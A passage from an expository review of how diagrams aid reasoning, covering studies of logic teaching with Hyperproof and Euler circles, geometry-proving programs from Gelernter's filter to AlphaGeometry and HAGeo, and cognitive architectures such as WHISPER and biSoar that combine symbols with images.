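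The next diagrams looked like a jigsaw puzzle. A path ran across the page with a gap for each city, and each person was a piece that fitted only the right gap. The task was to complete the path. Julia's piece had two ends because she appeared in both statements. For "but not both", each of the two pieces had an attachment that blocked the other's gap. The experiment used 48 Princeton students in four groups of 12. Two groups had diagrams and two had sentences. In each pair, one group's problems were about people and cities, and the other's were about switches and lights.

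| | Correct conclusions | Average time per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 46% | 135 seconds |
| Jigsaw diagrams | 74% | 99 seconds |

Both kinds of diagram carried the same information as the sentences, so the gain came from how the jigsaw presented it. The memory explanation fits well, since anyone can try a piece in or out of its gap without keeping a list of possibilities in mind. However, the jigsaw also suggested looking for every way to complete the path, and the students with sentences had no such hint. A group with the possibilities written out in words would have shown whether the drawing itself mattered. The students had either diagrams or sentences, so the experiment did not test the two together.

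### Circles for syllogisms

Experiments on syllogisms come closer to testing diagrams and sentences together, because they often supply diagrams alongside the written premises. Calvillo, DeLeeuw and Revlin reported in 2006 that traditional Euler circles could hurt deduction, while an unpublished study by Bauer and Johnson-Laird found that the circles helped people with difficult syllogisms but hindered them on easy ones.

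Sato and Mineshima (2015), in *How diagrams can support syllogistic reasoning*, suspected that the trouble came from the traditional conventions, which can require several drawings for one premise. They used a version with one drawing per premise, in which a partial overlap leaves the relation between two classes open. They compared it with Venn diagrams, which can express the same premises.

Suppose that all cellists are musicians and no climbers are musicians. With Euler circles, you draw the cellists inside the musicians, and the climbers apart from the musicians. When you combine the drawings by matching up the musicians' circles, the cellists and climbers end up apart, and you can see that no climbers are cellists. With Venn diagrams, each premise has only two circles, so you have to add the third to each drawing before you can lay one over the other. You shade part of the overlap between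 cellists and climbers for one premise and the rest for the other.

People with no training in logic did better with Euler diagrams than with Venn diagrams. The Venn diagrams became easier when Sato and his colleagues supplied all three circles from the start, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in working out that a circle was missing. The better explanation for the difference between the two kinds of diagram is that Euler circles leave less freedom in how they are drawn. Drawing the cellists inside the musicians and the climbers outside the musicians also separates the cellists from the climbers. Memory can't easily explain the difference, because both kinds of diagram keep the premises on paper.

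In an earlier experiment, Sato and Mineshima drew each class as a horizontal line, with one line lying within the span of another to show inclusion. The lines worked as well as Euler circles. Diagrams seem to help when their layout shows inclusion and exclusion directly, whether in one dimension or two.

*An fMRI analysis of the efficacy of Euler diagrams in logical reasoning* (Sato, Masuda and colleagues, 2015) found that people solved syllogisms faster with Euler diagrams than with sentences alone, and that three areas in the left frontal part of the brain were less active. The researchers took the faster answers as evidence that people were offloading mental work onto the page. That is plausible, but the reduced activity is weak evidence that diagrams ease the load on memory in particular, since a diagram that saved people search or inference might also reduce activity there.

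Euler diagrams can also cause problems because each drawing is specific. The size of a circle has no meaning, but *Visual bias of diagram in logical reasoning* describes how people sometimes fail to ignore size and shape, and make mistakes as a result. It can also be harder to see that nothing follows. If all Bs are As and no Cs are Bs, the C circle can lie outside A, cross it or sit inside it, so a single drawing would suggest a conclusion that the premises don't support. Sato, Wajima and Ueda, in *Strategy analysis of non-consequence inference with Euler diagrams*, proposed that people recognise such cases by going through the possible drawings.

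### Two logic courses

All these experiments lasted minutes. *Graphical effects in learning logic* (Cox, Stenning and Oberlander, 1994) followed two classes of first-year Stanford students through a whole course. One class learned first-order logic for a term with Hyperproof, using both the board and the sentences. The other used a traditional textbook and a version of Hyperproof with an empty board, so that both classes worked on computers. The classes had similar numbers of exercises, 72 and 77. Eight of the 30 students in the Hyperproof class dropped out, leaving 22, and 9 of the 22 in the sentence-only class dropped out, leaving 13.

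Before and after the course, the students took two tests on paper. One showed blocks on a board with some statements about their names, and asked in ordinary English what could or couldn't be proved. The other had two parts and used questions like those in the GRE, an American graduate school admission exam.

The analytical part had puzzles like this one. Six people need offices numbered 1 to 6 in a row. Green gets office 5 and can't have a smoker next door. Allen, White and Parker smoke. White and Black talk a lot and want to be neighbours, Braun is on the phone all day, and Parker needs silence in the offices alongside. The only non-smokers besides Green are Black and Braun, so they take 4 and 6. Black has to be next to White, so Black takes 4, White 3 and Braun 6. Parker can't be next to White, so Parker takes 1 and Allen 2. Cox and colleagues called such problems determinate because the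 facts allow only one or a few arrangements. Drawing a row of six boxes obviously helps.

The other part had indeterminate problems, in which people analyse an argument. For example, mercury from industrial pollution causes a disease, but an island without industry has a lot of that disease. The island's mercury may come from somewhere else, or the disease may have another cause. The facts given aren't enough to tell which, so there is no single situation to draw.

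Cox and colleagues used scores on the determinate puzzles to divide each class into stronger and weaker students. The scores on the blocks test then changed in opposite directions:

| | Hyperproof class | Sentence-only class |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger at determinate puzzles | Rose | Fell |
| Weaker at determinate puzzles | Fell slightly | Rose slightly |

If the courses had the same effects on both kinds of student, the chance of a pattern this strong would be below 1 in 100. By the end, the stronger Hyperproof students were ahead of the other three groups, which differed little from one another.

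The sentence-only class improved significantly more than the Hyperproof class on the indeterminate problems. Both classes improved on the determinate problems, where the Hyperproof class gained slightly more, but the difference wasn't statistically reliable.

These results only partly support the idea that diagrams help by limiting expressive freedom. If they do, practice with diagrams should help most with determinate problems, and practice with sentences most with indeterminate ones. The prediction about sentences held. The prediction about diagrams held for the stronger students on the blocks test, which resembled the Hyperproof course, but failed on the office-type puzzles. Cox and colleagues suggested that the results differed because the blocks test provides a diagram, whereas the office puzzles require people to make their own.

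Stenning, Cox and Oberlander (1995), in *Contrasting the cognitive effects of graphical and sentential logic teaching*, found that the stronger students in the sentence-only class lost marks mainly on questions about whether one statement is independent of others. The natural way to answer these questions is to imagine a situation in which that statement is false and the others are true, which is what Hyperproof students do on the board. The sentence-only course may have discouraged a habit that these students already had.

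The 1994 paper's abstract suggests instead that Hyperproof boosted weaker students. That claim seems to rest on the rough work students did beside their GRE answers. Weaker students' choices of tables and diagrams moved closer to those recommended in a preparation book after the Hyperproof course, and further from them after the sentence-only course, though moving further away didn't necessarily make students worse reasoners. Students may well learn to pick better diagrams before their scores rise, but the weaker Hyperproof students gained nothing on the blocks test.

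The study is too small and loosely controlled to support much more than this. The classes ran in different terms, and the students weren't randomly assigned. Cox and colleagues analysed the blocks scores of about 30 students in four groups, so each group averaged seven or eight. In the sentence-only class, the stronger students started ahead on the blocks test and the weaker ones then caught up. Chance variation in the first test could partly explain that pattern, but it can't so easily explain the Hyperproof class, where the two groups started level and then separated. The study also had no comparison group that took no logic course, so the general improvement on the determinate puzzles could be due to practice or to an easier second test. On the other hand, this was the first course anyone had taught with Hyperproof, and it did about as well as a course using a method refined over decades.

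### Spikes and layers

Hyperproof also logged the students' work in their final examination. In *Individual differences in proof structures following multimodal logic teaching*, Oberlander, Cox and colleagues (1996) analysed all 88 finished proofs, four from each of the 22 students, to find out whether the students who gained most simply preferred pictures.

They gave each board one point for each block whose size was known, one for each known shape and one for each known position. The small bag and the large bag in the earlier block puzzle lack only their shapes, so that board scores 4. Assuming that a is a cube raises the score to 5. The second premise then makes b a tetrahedron, which raises it to 6. A student who assumed both shapes at once would go straight from 4 to 6. On a graph of these scores, a proof that jumps to complete boards has spikes, and one that adds details gradually has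 layers. Two judges sorted the graphs into these types and disagreed about only two of the 88.

When the examination question started with a fully specified board, every proof was spiky. When it started with unknown blocks, the stronger students tended to produce layered proofs and the weaker ones spiky proofs. Their use of the rules also differed:

| Average uses per student | Stronger students (13) | Weaker students (9) |
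|---|---|---|
| Assume a board with some details still open | 11 | 6.9 |
| Assume a complete board | 17 | 20.7 |
| Apply (from sentences to board) | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Observe (from board to sentences) | 2.1 | 1 |

The weaker students therefore relied more on pictures. They tended to use Apply at the start and then draw one complete case after another, often without using the boards for anything further. The stronger students moved information both from sentences to diagrams and from diagrams to sentences throughout the proof. They assumed a partial board and then immediately applied a sentence to it 44 times, compared with seven times for the weaker students.

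This seems to be the most informative result from the classroom study. All 22 students had a heterogeneous system, but some made little use of the links between its two formats. The result also qualifies the idea about expressive freedom, because a diagram's limits help only people who know what it can leave open and when to leave it open. It offers little support for the search explanation, since the two groups took about the same time on every question.

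### The same steps in circles and formulas

Hyperproof's board and its sentences differ in so many ways that it is hard to say which difference matters. Monaghan and Stenning (1998), in *Effects of representational modality and thinking style on learning to solve reasoning*, problems, compared two ways of teaching syllogisms that match step by step. One uses Euler circles. The other uses short formulas, in which → means "if … then", & means "and" and ¬ means "not":

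- "All A are B" becomes A → B.
- "Some A are B" becomes A & B.
- "No A are B" becomes A → ¬B.
- "Some A are not B" becomes A & ¬B.

Stenning and Oberlander's example with circles had the premises "All A are B" and "Some C are not B". In formulas, these are A → B and C & ¬B. Something that is not B can't be A, so the C that is not B is not A either, and so some C are not A. With circles, the student finds the same individual, the C outside B. In both methods the student translates the premises, combines them and translates the result back into a sentence.

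Nine first-year students learned the circles and eight learned the formulas. Monaghan and Stenning paired students with similar scores on three pre-tests and put the members of each pair in different groups. In a session of up to an hour, each student worked on eight syllogisms, three of which had no valid conclusion. The researchers counted the student's errors and the tutor's interventions at each stage.

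On most measures, neither method was better overall, which fits the point that formulas can be as restricted as diagrams. Stenning and colleagues argued in 1995 that a diagram's remaining advantage is that people can more easily discover its restrictions and how to exploit them. A tutor who explains the method may remove most of that advantage.

The differences between students were larger. Those with high scores on GRE-type determinate puzzles made fewer errors than low scorers when combining circles, but more when combining formulas. A paper-folding test, in which people imagine where the holes will be when a folded and punched sheet is opened, predicted only how well students turned the final diagram back into a sentence. Monaghan and Stenning had expected it to predict skill at combining circles. A third test distinguished "holists", who like to connect everything at once, from "serialists",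 who work piece by piece. Serialists had more trouble than holists with the circles, but the two groups did about equally well with the formulas.

The GRE result comes closest to replicating the classroom finding, with different diagrams and an hour of teaching instead of a term. The other results are more tentative. Three pre-tests, three stages and two ways of counting difficulty give 18 possible interactions, of which nine were significant. Chance would produce far fewer if the 18 tests were independent, but they overlap heavily and all depend on the same 17 people.

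### Who gains from a mixed system

A single mixed design does not seem to suit every student. In the classroom study, the weaker students' scores on the blocks test fell slightly after the mixed course and rose slightly after the sentence-only one. In Monaghan and Stenning's experiment, low scorers on the GRE puzzles found formulas easier than circles. Stenning (1999), in *The cognitive consequences of modality assignment for educational communication*, argues that such differences depend on what each representation can express. They could also reflect what students had already learned to do with diagrams.

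Teachers could give each student the format that suits them or teach everyone to use both. Cox and colleagues leaned towards teaching both. They agreed with Barwise that efficient reasoning has to be heterogeneous, and objected to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's dismissal of graphics in programming courses as infantilising. But their evidence doesn't show which policy works better. To compare them, a researcher would have to assign students at random to matched, mismatched and mixed courses, and explicitly teach some of them when to switch between board and sentences. The logged proofs suggest that the weaker students lacked this last skill.

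A program that converts between diagrams and sentences whenever it is efficient might model Hyperproof's stronger students fairly well, but it would model the weaker ones poorly, even though they had the same rules and board. To model both groups, it would need some setting for how readily it converts information and how much detail it commits to at each step.

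## What has a diagram added to programs that prove geometry theorems?

A researcher can run a program on the same problem with and without a diagram, which is not possible with a student. Plane geometry suits this test well because a theorem's premises and goal can be stated in sentences, and one can also draw a figure in which the premises are true. Programs have been proving such theorems since the late 1950s, some with a figure and some without.

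### Gelernter's filter

Herbert Gelernter and his colleagues at IBM described their "geometry machine" in 1959 and 1960. It worked backwards from the goal. It listed statements that would be enough to prove the goal, called subgoals, then looked for ways to prove those, until it reached the premises. It also had a figure, in the form of coordinates for the named points, and dropped any subgoal that was false in the figure.

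In a small example, point D lies on the bisector of angle B, and A and C are the points where perpendiculars from D meet the two sides of the angle. The goal is to prove that AD = CD. In the figure, B is at (0, 0), D at (5, 0), A at (3.2, 2.4) and C at (3.2, −2.4). Then AB = CB = 4, AD = CD = 3, BD = 5 and AC = 4.8.

One way to prove that two segments are equal is to find congruent triangles in which they are matching sides. AD is a side of triangles ADB and ADC, and CD is a side of CDB and CDA. That gives four pairs of triangles, and each pair can match in two ways, which makes eight subgoals. In the table, matching corners are listed in the same order.

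| Subgoal | Other sides that must be equal | Lengths in the figure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADB ≅ CDB | AB = CB, DB = DB | 4 and 4, 5 and 5 | Keep |
| ADB ≅ DCB | AB = DB, DB = CB | 4 and 5, 5 and 4 | Drop |
| ADB ≅ CDA | AB = CA, DB = DA | 4 and 4.8, 5 and 3 | Drop |
| ADB ≅ DCA | AB = DA, DB = CA | 4 and 3, 5 and 4.8 | Drop |
| ADC ≅ CDB | AC = CB, DC = DB | 4.8 and 4, 3 and 5 | Drop |
| ADC ≅ DCB | AC = DB, DC = CB | 4.8 and 5, 3 and 4 | Drop |
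| ADC ≅ CDA | AC = CA, DC = DA | 4.8 and 4.8, 3 and 3 | Keep |
| ADC ≅ DCA | AC = DA, DC = CA | 4.8 and 3, 3 and 4.8 | Drop |

The subgoal ADC ≅ CDA is true but not much help, since it includes the goal. The other remaining subgoal, ADB ≅ CDB, follows from the premises: the two angles at B are equal, the angles at A and C are right angles, and the triangles share the side BD. Without the figure, the program would also have tried to prove the six false subgoals, and each attempt would have produced more subgoals.

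Gelernter's group estimated that their program would face about 1,000 subgoals at each stage without the diagram, and that checking them against the diagram left about five. At that rate, a search three stages deep would have 125 branches instead of a billion.

### Why a figure can reject a subgoal but not prove one

As with Hyperproof's boards, if the premises are true in a figure and a subgoal is false in it, the subgoal doesn't follow from the premises, so the program can safely drop it. But a figure can't prove a subgoal, because a statement can be true in one figure by accident. Suppose the angle at B in the example happens to be a right angle. Then ABCD is a square, and the subgoals ADB ≅ DCA and ADC ≅ DCB also pass the check, although neither follows from the premises. Trying to prove them would take the program some time, but it wouldn't produce a false theorem, because the program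 still has to prove any subgoal that passes.

Rejecting a subgoal is safe only if the figure is accurate. In the table, AC and DB differ by just 4%, so a program with a badly drawn figure and a wide margin of error could treat them as equal. Too narrow a margin is worse, because rounding could make the program reject a true subgoal that the proof needs.

The figure doesn't have to look like anything for this to work. Reiter's *The Use of Models in Automatic Theorem-Proving* (1972) generalised Gelernter's program to arbitrary formulas and models. A model here is any situation in which the premises are true, as in logic, not a mental model in Johnson-Laird's sense. Funt's *Problem-Solving with Diagrammatic Representations* (1980) explained that if two situations both satisfy a theory, a program can sometimes learn about one by observing the other, without deriving anything from the theory.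 But the program has to know which features carry over. You can test a pile of blocks on Earth to find out whether a similar pile would stand on the moon, but you have to allow for the difference in gravity.

Gelernter's coordinates seem to meet Sloman's conditions for an analogical representation. Each pair of numbers stands for a point, and the program computes the distance between two points from their numbers, without a stored sentence about it. The specificity that prevented the printer table from expressing "exactly two printers have F1" makes the coordinates useful here. A figure fixes every length and angle, so the program can test any subgoal in it.

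### What the figure does in AlphaGeometry

Gelernter's program could prune a search but had more trouble with theorems whose proofs need a point the problem doesn't mention, because there are infinitely many points to try. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, a program built at Google DeepMind and New York University that uses a language model to suggest such points.

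A symbolic engine first deduces everything it can from the premises. If it doesn't reach the goal, the language model proposes one new point, and the engine tries again. Suppose AB = AC in a triangle, and the goal is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The engine fails at first. The language model then adds D, the midpoint of BC, which gives two congruent triangles, ABD and ACD, and the engine finishes the proof.

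The engine combines geometric rules with algebra. It treats the direction of each line as an unknown number, so a statement about equal angles becomes an equation between differences of directions. For instance, from a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d, it deduces that b = d, meaning that lines b and d are parallel. The language model learned from 100 million theorems that the engine had proved from random premises.

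Trinh and colleagues tested the system on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, and compared it with versions that lacked some of its parts:

| System | Problems solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing whole proofs | 0 |
| Geometric rules | 7 |
| Rules and algebra | 14 |
| Rules and algebra, with points suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
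| Rules and algebra, with points from hand-written heuristics | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

None of these comparisons removes the figure, which is part of the engine. AlphaGeometry's language model works only with text, but the engine has coordinates for every point and checks each proof step numerically as well as logically. It also needs the coordinates to apply some rules, for example to check that three points don't lie on one line.

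These numerical checks can't catch every gap in a proof, because a statement can be true in the figure even though the program hasn't proved it. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (Duan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) found that one step in AlphaGeometry's proof of a 2020 problem assumes, without proving it, that three points lie on one line. The paper therefore counts 24 problems solved by AlphaGeometry instead of 25.

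AlphaGeometry 2 makes the figure's role more explicit. According to Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, its proofs state three kinds of fact that the engine checks in the figure:

- two points are distinct;
- two triples of points run in the same direction, both clockwise or both anticlockwise;
- one segment is shorter than another.

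The engine needs the last of these for triangles that match in two sides and an angle that isn't between them. Such triangles can differ in shape unless the side opposite the angle is the longer of those two sides.

The figure therefore does supply some premises, which Gelernter's rule about rejecting and proving seems to forbid. *Euclid-Omni* (2026), which describes a geometry system, explains that a program may read from the diagram that two points are on the same side of a line. But the problem must state that two lengths are equal, or the program must derive it. This is probably because small errors in the diagram rarely affect the first kind of fact. Nudging a point slightly usually leaves it on the same side of a line, but almost always makes two equal lengths unequal.

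Which side of a line a point is on, and the order of points along a line, can still vary from one correct figure to another. A proof that uses these facts covers only figures with the same arrangement, and other arrangements may need their own proofs. A famous false proof that every triangle has two equal sides relies on a sketch with a point on the wrong side of a line. Accurate coordinates would prevent that mistake, but they don't show that a theorem holds for every arrangement.

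### Hints for the language model

In AlphaGeometry 2, the figure also helps the language model choose new points. Before suggesting any, the model receives three lists as text: facts the engine can deduce from the premises, further facts it could deduce if it also assumed the goal, and further facts that are true in the figure but that it can't deduce either way. The facts in the third list are free rides, read from the figure without deduction, and the proof may need some of them.

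A program that uses a figure must first draw it, which is hard for some problems. In one example, the centre of a triangle's inscribed circle must be twice as far from corner A as from corner B. Most triangles don't meet this condition, so the program can't draw an arbitrary triangle and then add the point. For problems like this, Chervonyi and colleagues wrote a program that starts with rough positions and adjusts all the coordinates together until the conditions hold. It found figures for 43 of 44 IMO problems, each within an hour.

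The program includes the goal among the conditions, so the figure can't show that the supposed theorem is false. This does no harm for a true theorem, because the goal holds in every correct figure.

AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of a set of 50 problems that covers all the IMO geometry from 2000 to 2024. The first AlphaGeometry solved 27 of them, and an average gold medallist would have solved about 41. The new engine solved 16 by itself. Again, no test removed the figure or the list of facts read from it. The improvement also came from a larger language model, a wider formal language, a better search and an engine over 300 times faster, so the scores don't show how much that list contributed.

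AlphaGeometry 2 also solved the 2024 IMO's geometry problem within 30 seconds, as part of a Google DeepMind system that reached the silver-medal standard. The system's other part, AlphaProof, writes proofs in Lean, a general-purpose formal language. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* explains that Lean's library lacked so much geometry at the time that it was impractical even to state many of the questions.

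### Measuring what a figure adds

Duan and colleagues came closest to isolating what the diagram contributes. Their system, HAGeo, uses an engine like AlphaGeometry's but no neural network, and it picks new points by looking for coincidences in the coordinates.

For example, suppose a triangle has corners at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (1, 3). Its altitudes, the lines from each corner perpendicular to the opposite side, meet at (1, 1). The midpoint between there and the top corner is (1, 2). The circle through the midpoints of the three sides has its centre at (1.5, 1), and the square of its radius is 1.25. The point (1, 2) is on this circle, since 0.5² + 1² = 1.25, even though the circle wasn't used to define it. HAGeo treats such a point as a promising addition. It also looks for places where three or more lines or circles meet, and for reflected points that land on an existing line or circle. In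 each attempt it randomly selects up to six rounds of points from its candidates and runs the engine again.

The comparison system added points at random. On the 30 IMO problems, the engine alone solved 15, random points raised that to 25, and HAGeo solved 28. This makes the language model's part in the first AlphaGeometry's result look less important, since random points did as well with a faster engine. Duan and colleagues also collected 409 harder problems with difficulty ratings from users of a mathematics app. HAGeo and the random system had up to 8,192 attempts at each:

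| Difficulty | Problems | Random points | Points chosen with the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 161 | 128 | 149 |
| 3 to 4 | 112 | 69 | 93 |
| 4 to 5 | 71 | 18 | 36 |
| 5 to 6 | 43 | 3 | 7 |
| 6 to 7 | 22 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 409 | 218 | 287 |

This is good evidence that a figure helps find proofs. The engine and the number of attempts were the same, and the figure made a proportionally larger difference on harder problems. However, the random system also had a figure, because the engine can't run without one, so the gap measures only the benefit of using the figure to choose points. AlphaGeometry solved 177 of the 409, but it ran on far less hardware than in its original test, so its score is a less useful comparison.

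Other recent systems use figures mainly for speed. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a geometry engine, Yuclid, that first finds every instance of a rule whose conditions and conclusion are both true in the figure, then tries to prove only those. *GenesisGeo* (2025) compares the numerical directions of segments and discards combinations that don't match before it does any symbolic work. Both methods adapt Gelernter's filter to programs that reason forwards. With figures already prepared, Yuclid took about 0.4 seconds on one processor core to solve 17 of the 30 IMO problems and run out of deductions on the rest. Some of that speed comes from other optimisations.

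### Geometry without a figure

Algebra can prove theorems without a figure. If letters replace the numbers in the first example, D is at (d, 0) and the sides of the angle pass through (p, q) and (p, −q), with d, p and q all positive. The distance from D to either side is then dq/√(p² + q²). This proves AD = CD for every such figure, whereas the numerical coordinates gave a distance of 3 in one figure.

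Wu's method, from the 1970s, systematically turns a theorem into polynomial equations. Trinh and colleagues credited it with solving 10 of the 30 IMO problems. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that it solved 15 alone, 21 together with AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine, and 27 together with the whole of AlphaGeometry. Its proofs are hard to read, and large problems can take a lot of time and memory. But a method that uses only formulas can solve many of these problems, including some that AlphaGeometry can't.

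Chervonyi and colleagues also trained a version of AlphaGeometry 2's language model that received the diagram as a picture along with the text. Alone, it solved no more IMO problems than the text-only version, but its suggestions were slightly different and helped when the two were combined. They suspected that olympiad diagrams are too crowded and that the model lost spatial information when it divided the picture into patches. They also noted that the text already included facts from the figure, and that many contestants solve such problems by calculation. The test therefore shows only that the picture added little to a system that already had the coordinates.

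AlphaGeometry and similar systems can only work on problems written in their own formal languages. AlphaGeometry 2's language can't express 12% of IMO geometry problems, such as those about inequalities or solid shapes. Google's Gemini model translated 33 of 44 IMO problems into it correctly. General models can read any problem in ordinary language, but early in 2025, OpenAI's o1 and a Gemini reasoning model solved none of the 50 problems in Chervonyi and colleagues' comparison. That July, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO, including the geometry problem, with proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI said that its model had no tools, which rules out a separate geometry engine.

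Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced in July 2026 that their systems had scored 100% at that year's IMO, according to AFP. The scores alone don't show whether either system used a geometry engine or a figure. A general model could choose coordinates in its written reasoning and test a guess against them, which would work like Gelernter's filter without a separate component.

A program therefore does not need a separate diagram component to solve olympiad geometry, at least for the 2025 problem, but having one can greatly reduce the computing required. HAGeo solved that problem in under 20 seconds on a 64-core machine without a neural network, once someone had translated it. A direct test would give one general model the same problems with and without a tool for checking numerical figures, then compare the errors and the computing time.

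## How have models of the mind combined symbols with images and maps?

A geometry program has to handle only one subject. Researchers who model the whole mind have to decide, for any task, what to store as sentences, what to store as a layout, and how to direct each question to the right store. A cognitive architecture is a fixed set of memories and procedures that serves every task. One early program divided its work between sentences and layouts, but only to predict how a pile of blocks falls.

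### A retina for falling blocks

Funt's program, WHISPER, starts from a side view of the pile in the form of a grid of characters. Each cell shows which block, if any, covers that spot. A separate part, the high-level reasoner, has rules of everyday physics. For example, a block topples if it hangs over too far, and slides if it rests on a slope. None of the rules is specific to a particular shape.

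The reasoner gets facts about shapes through a simulated retina, a set of small processors arranged in rings, with fine detail in the middle and less towards the edge. It points the retina at a spot in the picture and runs one of a few general tests, such as finding the centre of a shape or the places where two shapes touch.

One test simulates rotating a block without changing the picture. Each processor that covers the block passes its mark to the next processor round the ring. If a mark arrives where another block already is, the test predicts a collision. Each ring has 36 processors, so this takes at most 36 steps, whatever the block's shape. Blocks look slightly too big on the coarse retina, so the test sometimes predicts a collision that wouldn't happen, but it never misses a real one. To correct for this, the reasoner redraws the block just short of the expected collision, looks at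 the gap with the fine centre of the retina, and closes it.

In Funt's main example, a large block B sits on a tall pillar and hangs over one side. Near the pillar, block D balances on the tip of a small triangle. The program, WHISPER, finds that B is unstable, turns it about the pillar's top corner, and discovers that it hits D, a collision nobody had specified in advance. It then starts again from the new picture. B's weight tips D onto the table, and B, now unsupported, falls onto D again. The analysis ends there because the problem has become too complicated for the rules.

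The new picture also reduces the frame problem, the difficulty of working out what an action changes and what it leaves alone. A program that described the pile in sentences would have to find and correct every statement about what B touches, whereas WHISPER redraws B and reads the new contacts from the picture. In another example, a block slides across one support and on to the next because their tops line up. The tops form one continuous line in the picture, so the program doesn't need a rule for joining them.

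Some questions, such as whether a pillar will tip over, need both a picture to supply the lengths and a formula to supply the rule. Suppose a slab weighing 6 rests on two pillars, and its centre is twice as far from the left pillar as from the right one. The left pillar then carries a third of the weight, which is 2. If the slab presses down on that pillar 2 units outside the point about which it would tip, and the pillar weighs 5 with its centre 1 unit inside that point, the pillar stays up, because 5 × 1 is more than 2 × 2.

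A still picture can't show speed, and WHISPER moves blocks one at a time, so it can miss a collision between two blocks that fall at the same time. Funt ran it on a few problems of this sort but did not compare it with a program that used only sentences or with data from people.

### Two formats in one memory

Soar is a cognitive architecture that dates from the early 1980s. The human mind inspired its structure, according to *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022). Its working memory holds statements about the current situation, such as "A is on B", and its long-term memory holds if-then rules. In each cycle the rules propose possible steps, and Soar chooses one and carries it out. If it gets stuck, it creates a subgoal and stores the solution as a new rule.

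Chandrasekaran, Kurup and Banerjee (2005), in *A diagrammatic reasoning architecture*, proposed that a problem solver's current state should have two components, a set of statements and a diagram. Kurup and Chandrasekaran (2006), in *Multi-modal Cognitive Architectures*, built this into Soar to create biSoar. Its diagrams contain only points, curves and regions, with their positions. Soar's rules specify what these represent, so a region might be a block and a point might be a city. A rule can determine whether block A is inside box B1 by calling a perception routine that checks whether region A is inside region B1. Other routines change the diagram. A rule can also test or change both components at once.

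New relations are easier to add in biSoar than in ordinary Soar. Ordinary Soar handles the frame problem by giving each action a list of statements to add and a list to delete, and assuming that everything else stays the same. Suppose the programmer adds the relation "immediately to the right of". Putting one block on top of another can change which blocks are next to each other, so the programmer has to revise the stacking rule too. In the worst case, the programmer has to revise every action. In biSoar, the programmer adds one routine that detects the relation and one that produces it, and doesn't have to change the stacking rule.

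Kurup and Chandrasekaran also compared the steps the two systems take. Suppose blocks E, F and H are stacked on A, and the goal is to put G somewhere above A. Ordinary Soar finds the top block by working up the stack one statement at a time, so 20 blocks would take 20 steps. BiSoar finds it with one call to a routine named "topmost".

This count overstates the advantage of diagrams. The routine has to do its own searching, and Kurup and Chandrasekaran concede that a cycle that calls such a routine could take much longer than an ordinary one. The argument about new relations is stronger, but it depends on storing positions and working out relations only when they are needed, which a list of coordinates written as sentences would also allow.

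Researchers have also used biSoar to model how people remember routes. When people sketch a route from memory, they tend to straighten its bends. Chandrasekaran and Kurup (2006), in *A Bimodal Cognitive Architecture*, gave biSoar a road map and asked it for a route between two places. At each junction, the program measured the straight-line distance to the destination from each possible next junction. In one step the distances were 80 and 50, so it chose the junction at 50. It then copied that stretch of road into memory. The copy keeps only the two ends of the stretch, because the program attended to nothing else, so the recalled road is straight.

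They suggest that the same mechanism could help explain a well-known mistake in geography. Many people think San Diego is west of Reno, because California is west of Nevada, but San Diego is further east. Someone who remembered the outlines of the two states without their slant would get this wrong.

The model shows that biSoar can produce straightened routes, but not that people straighten them for the same reason. Its builders stipulated that a curve becomes a straight line when the program attends to it, and they did not fit the model to measurements of anyone's sketches. They also gave an alternative explanation, that people remember only where the main towns are and connect them when they draw. They wrote that because architectures have so many adjustable parts, building a successful model can't establish whether its explanation is correct.

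### Numbers, pixels and a scouting mission

John Laird, one of Soar's creators, took a different approach with Scott Lathrop. Their 2009 paper, *Extending Cognitive Architectures with Mental Imagery*, describes a system with three formats. It keeps Soar's statements and adds two memories, one that records each object's position, size and orientation as numbers and one that holds bitmaps (grids of coloured pixels). Soar's rules can't read the numbers or pixels directly, whereas they can read the diagrams in biSoar. Instead, they send a command, such as "construct this scene" or "compare these two areas", and get a symbolic answer back.

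Lathrop and Laird tested the system in a simulated army exercise. Two robot scouts had to keep track of three enemy vehicles and report their positions. Terrain hid the scouts from each other, so the lead scout had to work out what its teammate could see. To find out how much of an enemy's likely path the teammate covers, the system follows these steps:

- It builds a scene from the known positions and turns it into a bitmap.
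- It marks obstacles, then spreads bands of colour outwards from the start, going round the obstacles, until they reach the enemy's likely goal.
- It traces a path through the bands.
- It draws the teammate's field of view over the path and measures the overlap.

Some of this work uses rules that act on pixels, such as "if a black pixel is next to a grey one, turn the grey one white". Soar then receives the fact that the view and the path overlap, and the length of the overlap. If the overlap is too short, Soar can order the teammate to turn.

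Over 30 trials, this agent gave its commander more information about the enemy, and for longer, than an agent with the same task knowledge but only symbols. It also sent more reports. The symbols-only agent often turned the scouts too far or not far enough, and so missed the enemy.

This is one of the few direct tests of a mixed architecture against a single-format version of itself, and the mixed version did better. But the test covered only one task, in a simulation that Lathrop and Laird had built. The symbols-only agent's errors also suggest that it failed for lack of precision. An agent with exact positions and some trigonometry, but no bitmaps, might have done as well, but they did not test one.

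Wintermute, in *Imagery in Cognitive Architecture*, argues that the main reason to combine symbols with imagery is precision. Whether two jigsaw pieces fit depends on the exact shape of both, and whether a car will fit into a parking space depends on exactly how it turns. No set of symbols chosen in advance can capture the right details for every task. Anderson's proof that one format can mimic another requires a translation that loses nothing, but Wintermute thinks a general-purpose system's symbols will nearly always omit some details. The system therefore also needs a more detailed representation to consult. He demonstrated his version of Soar with one agent that plays an arcade game and another that plans a car's movements.

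### The poverty conjecture

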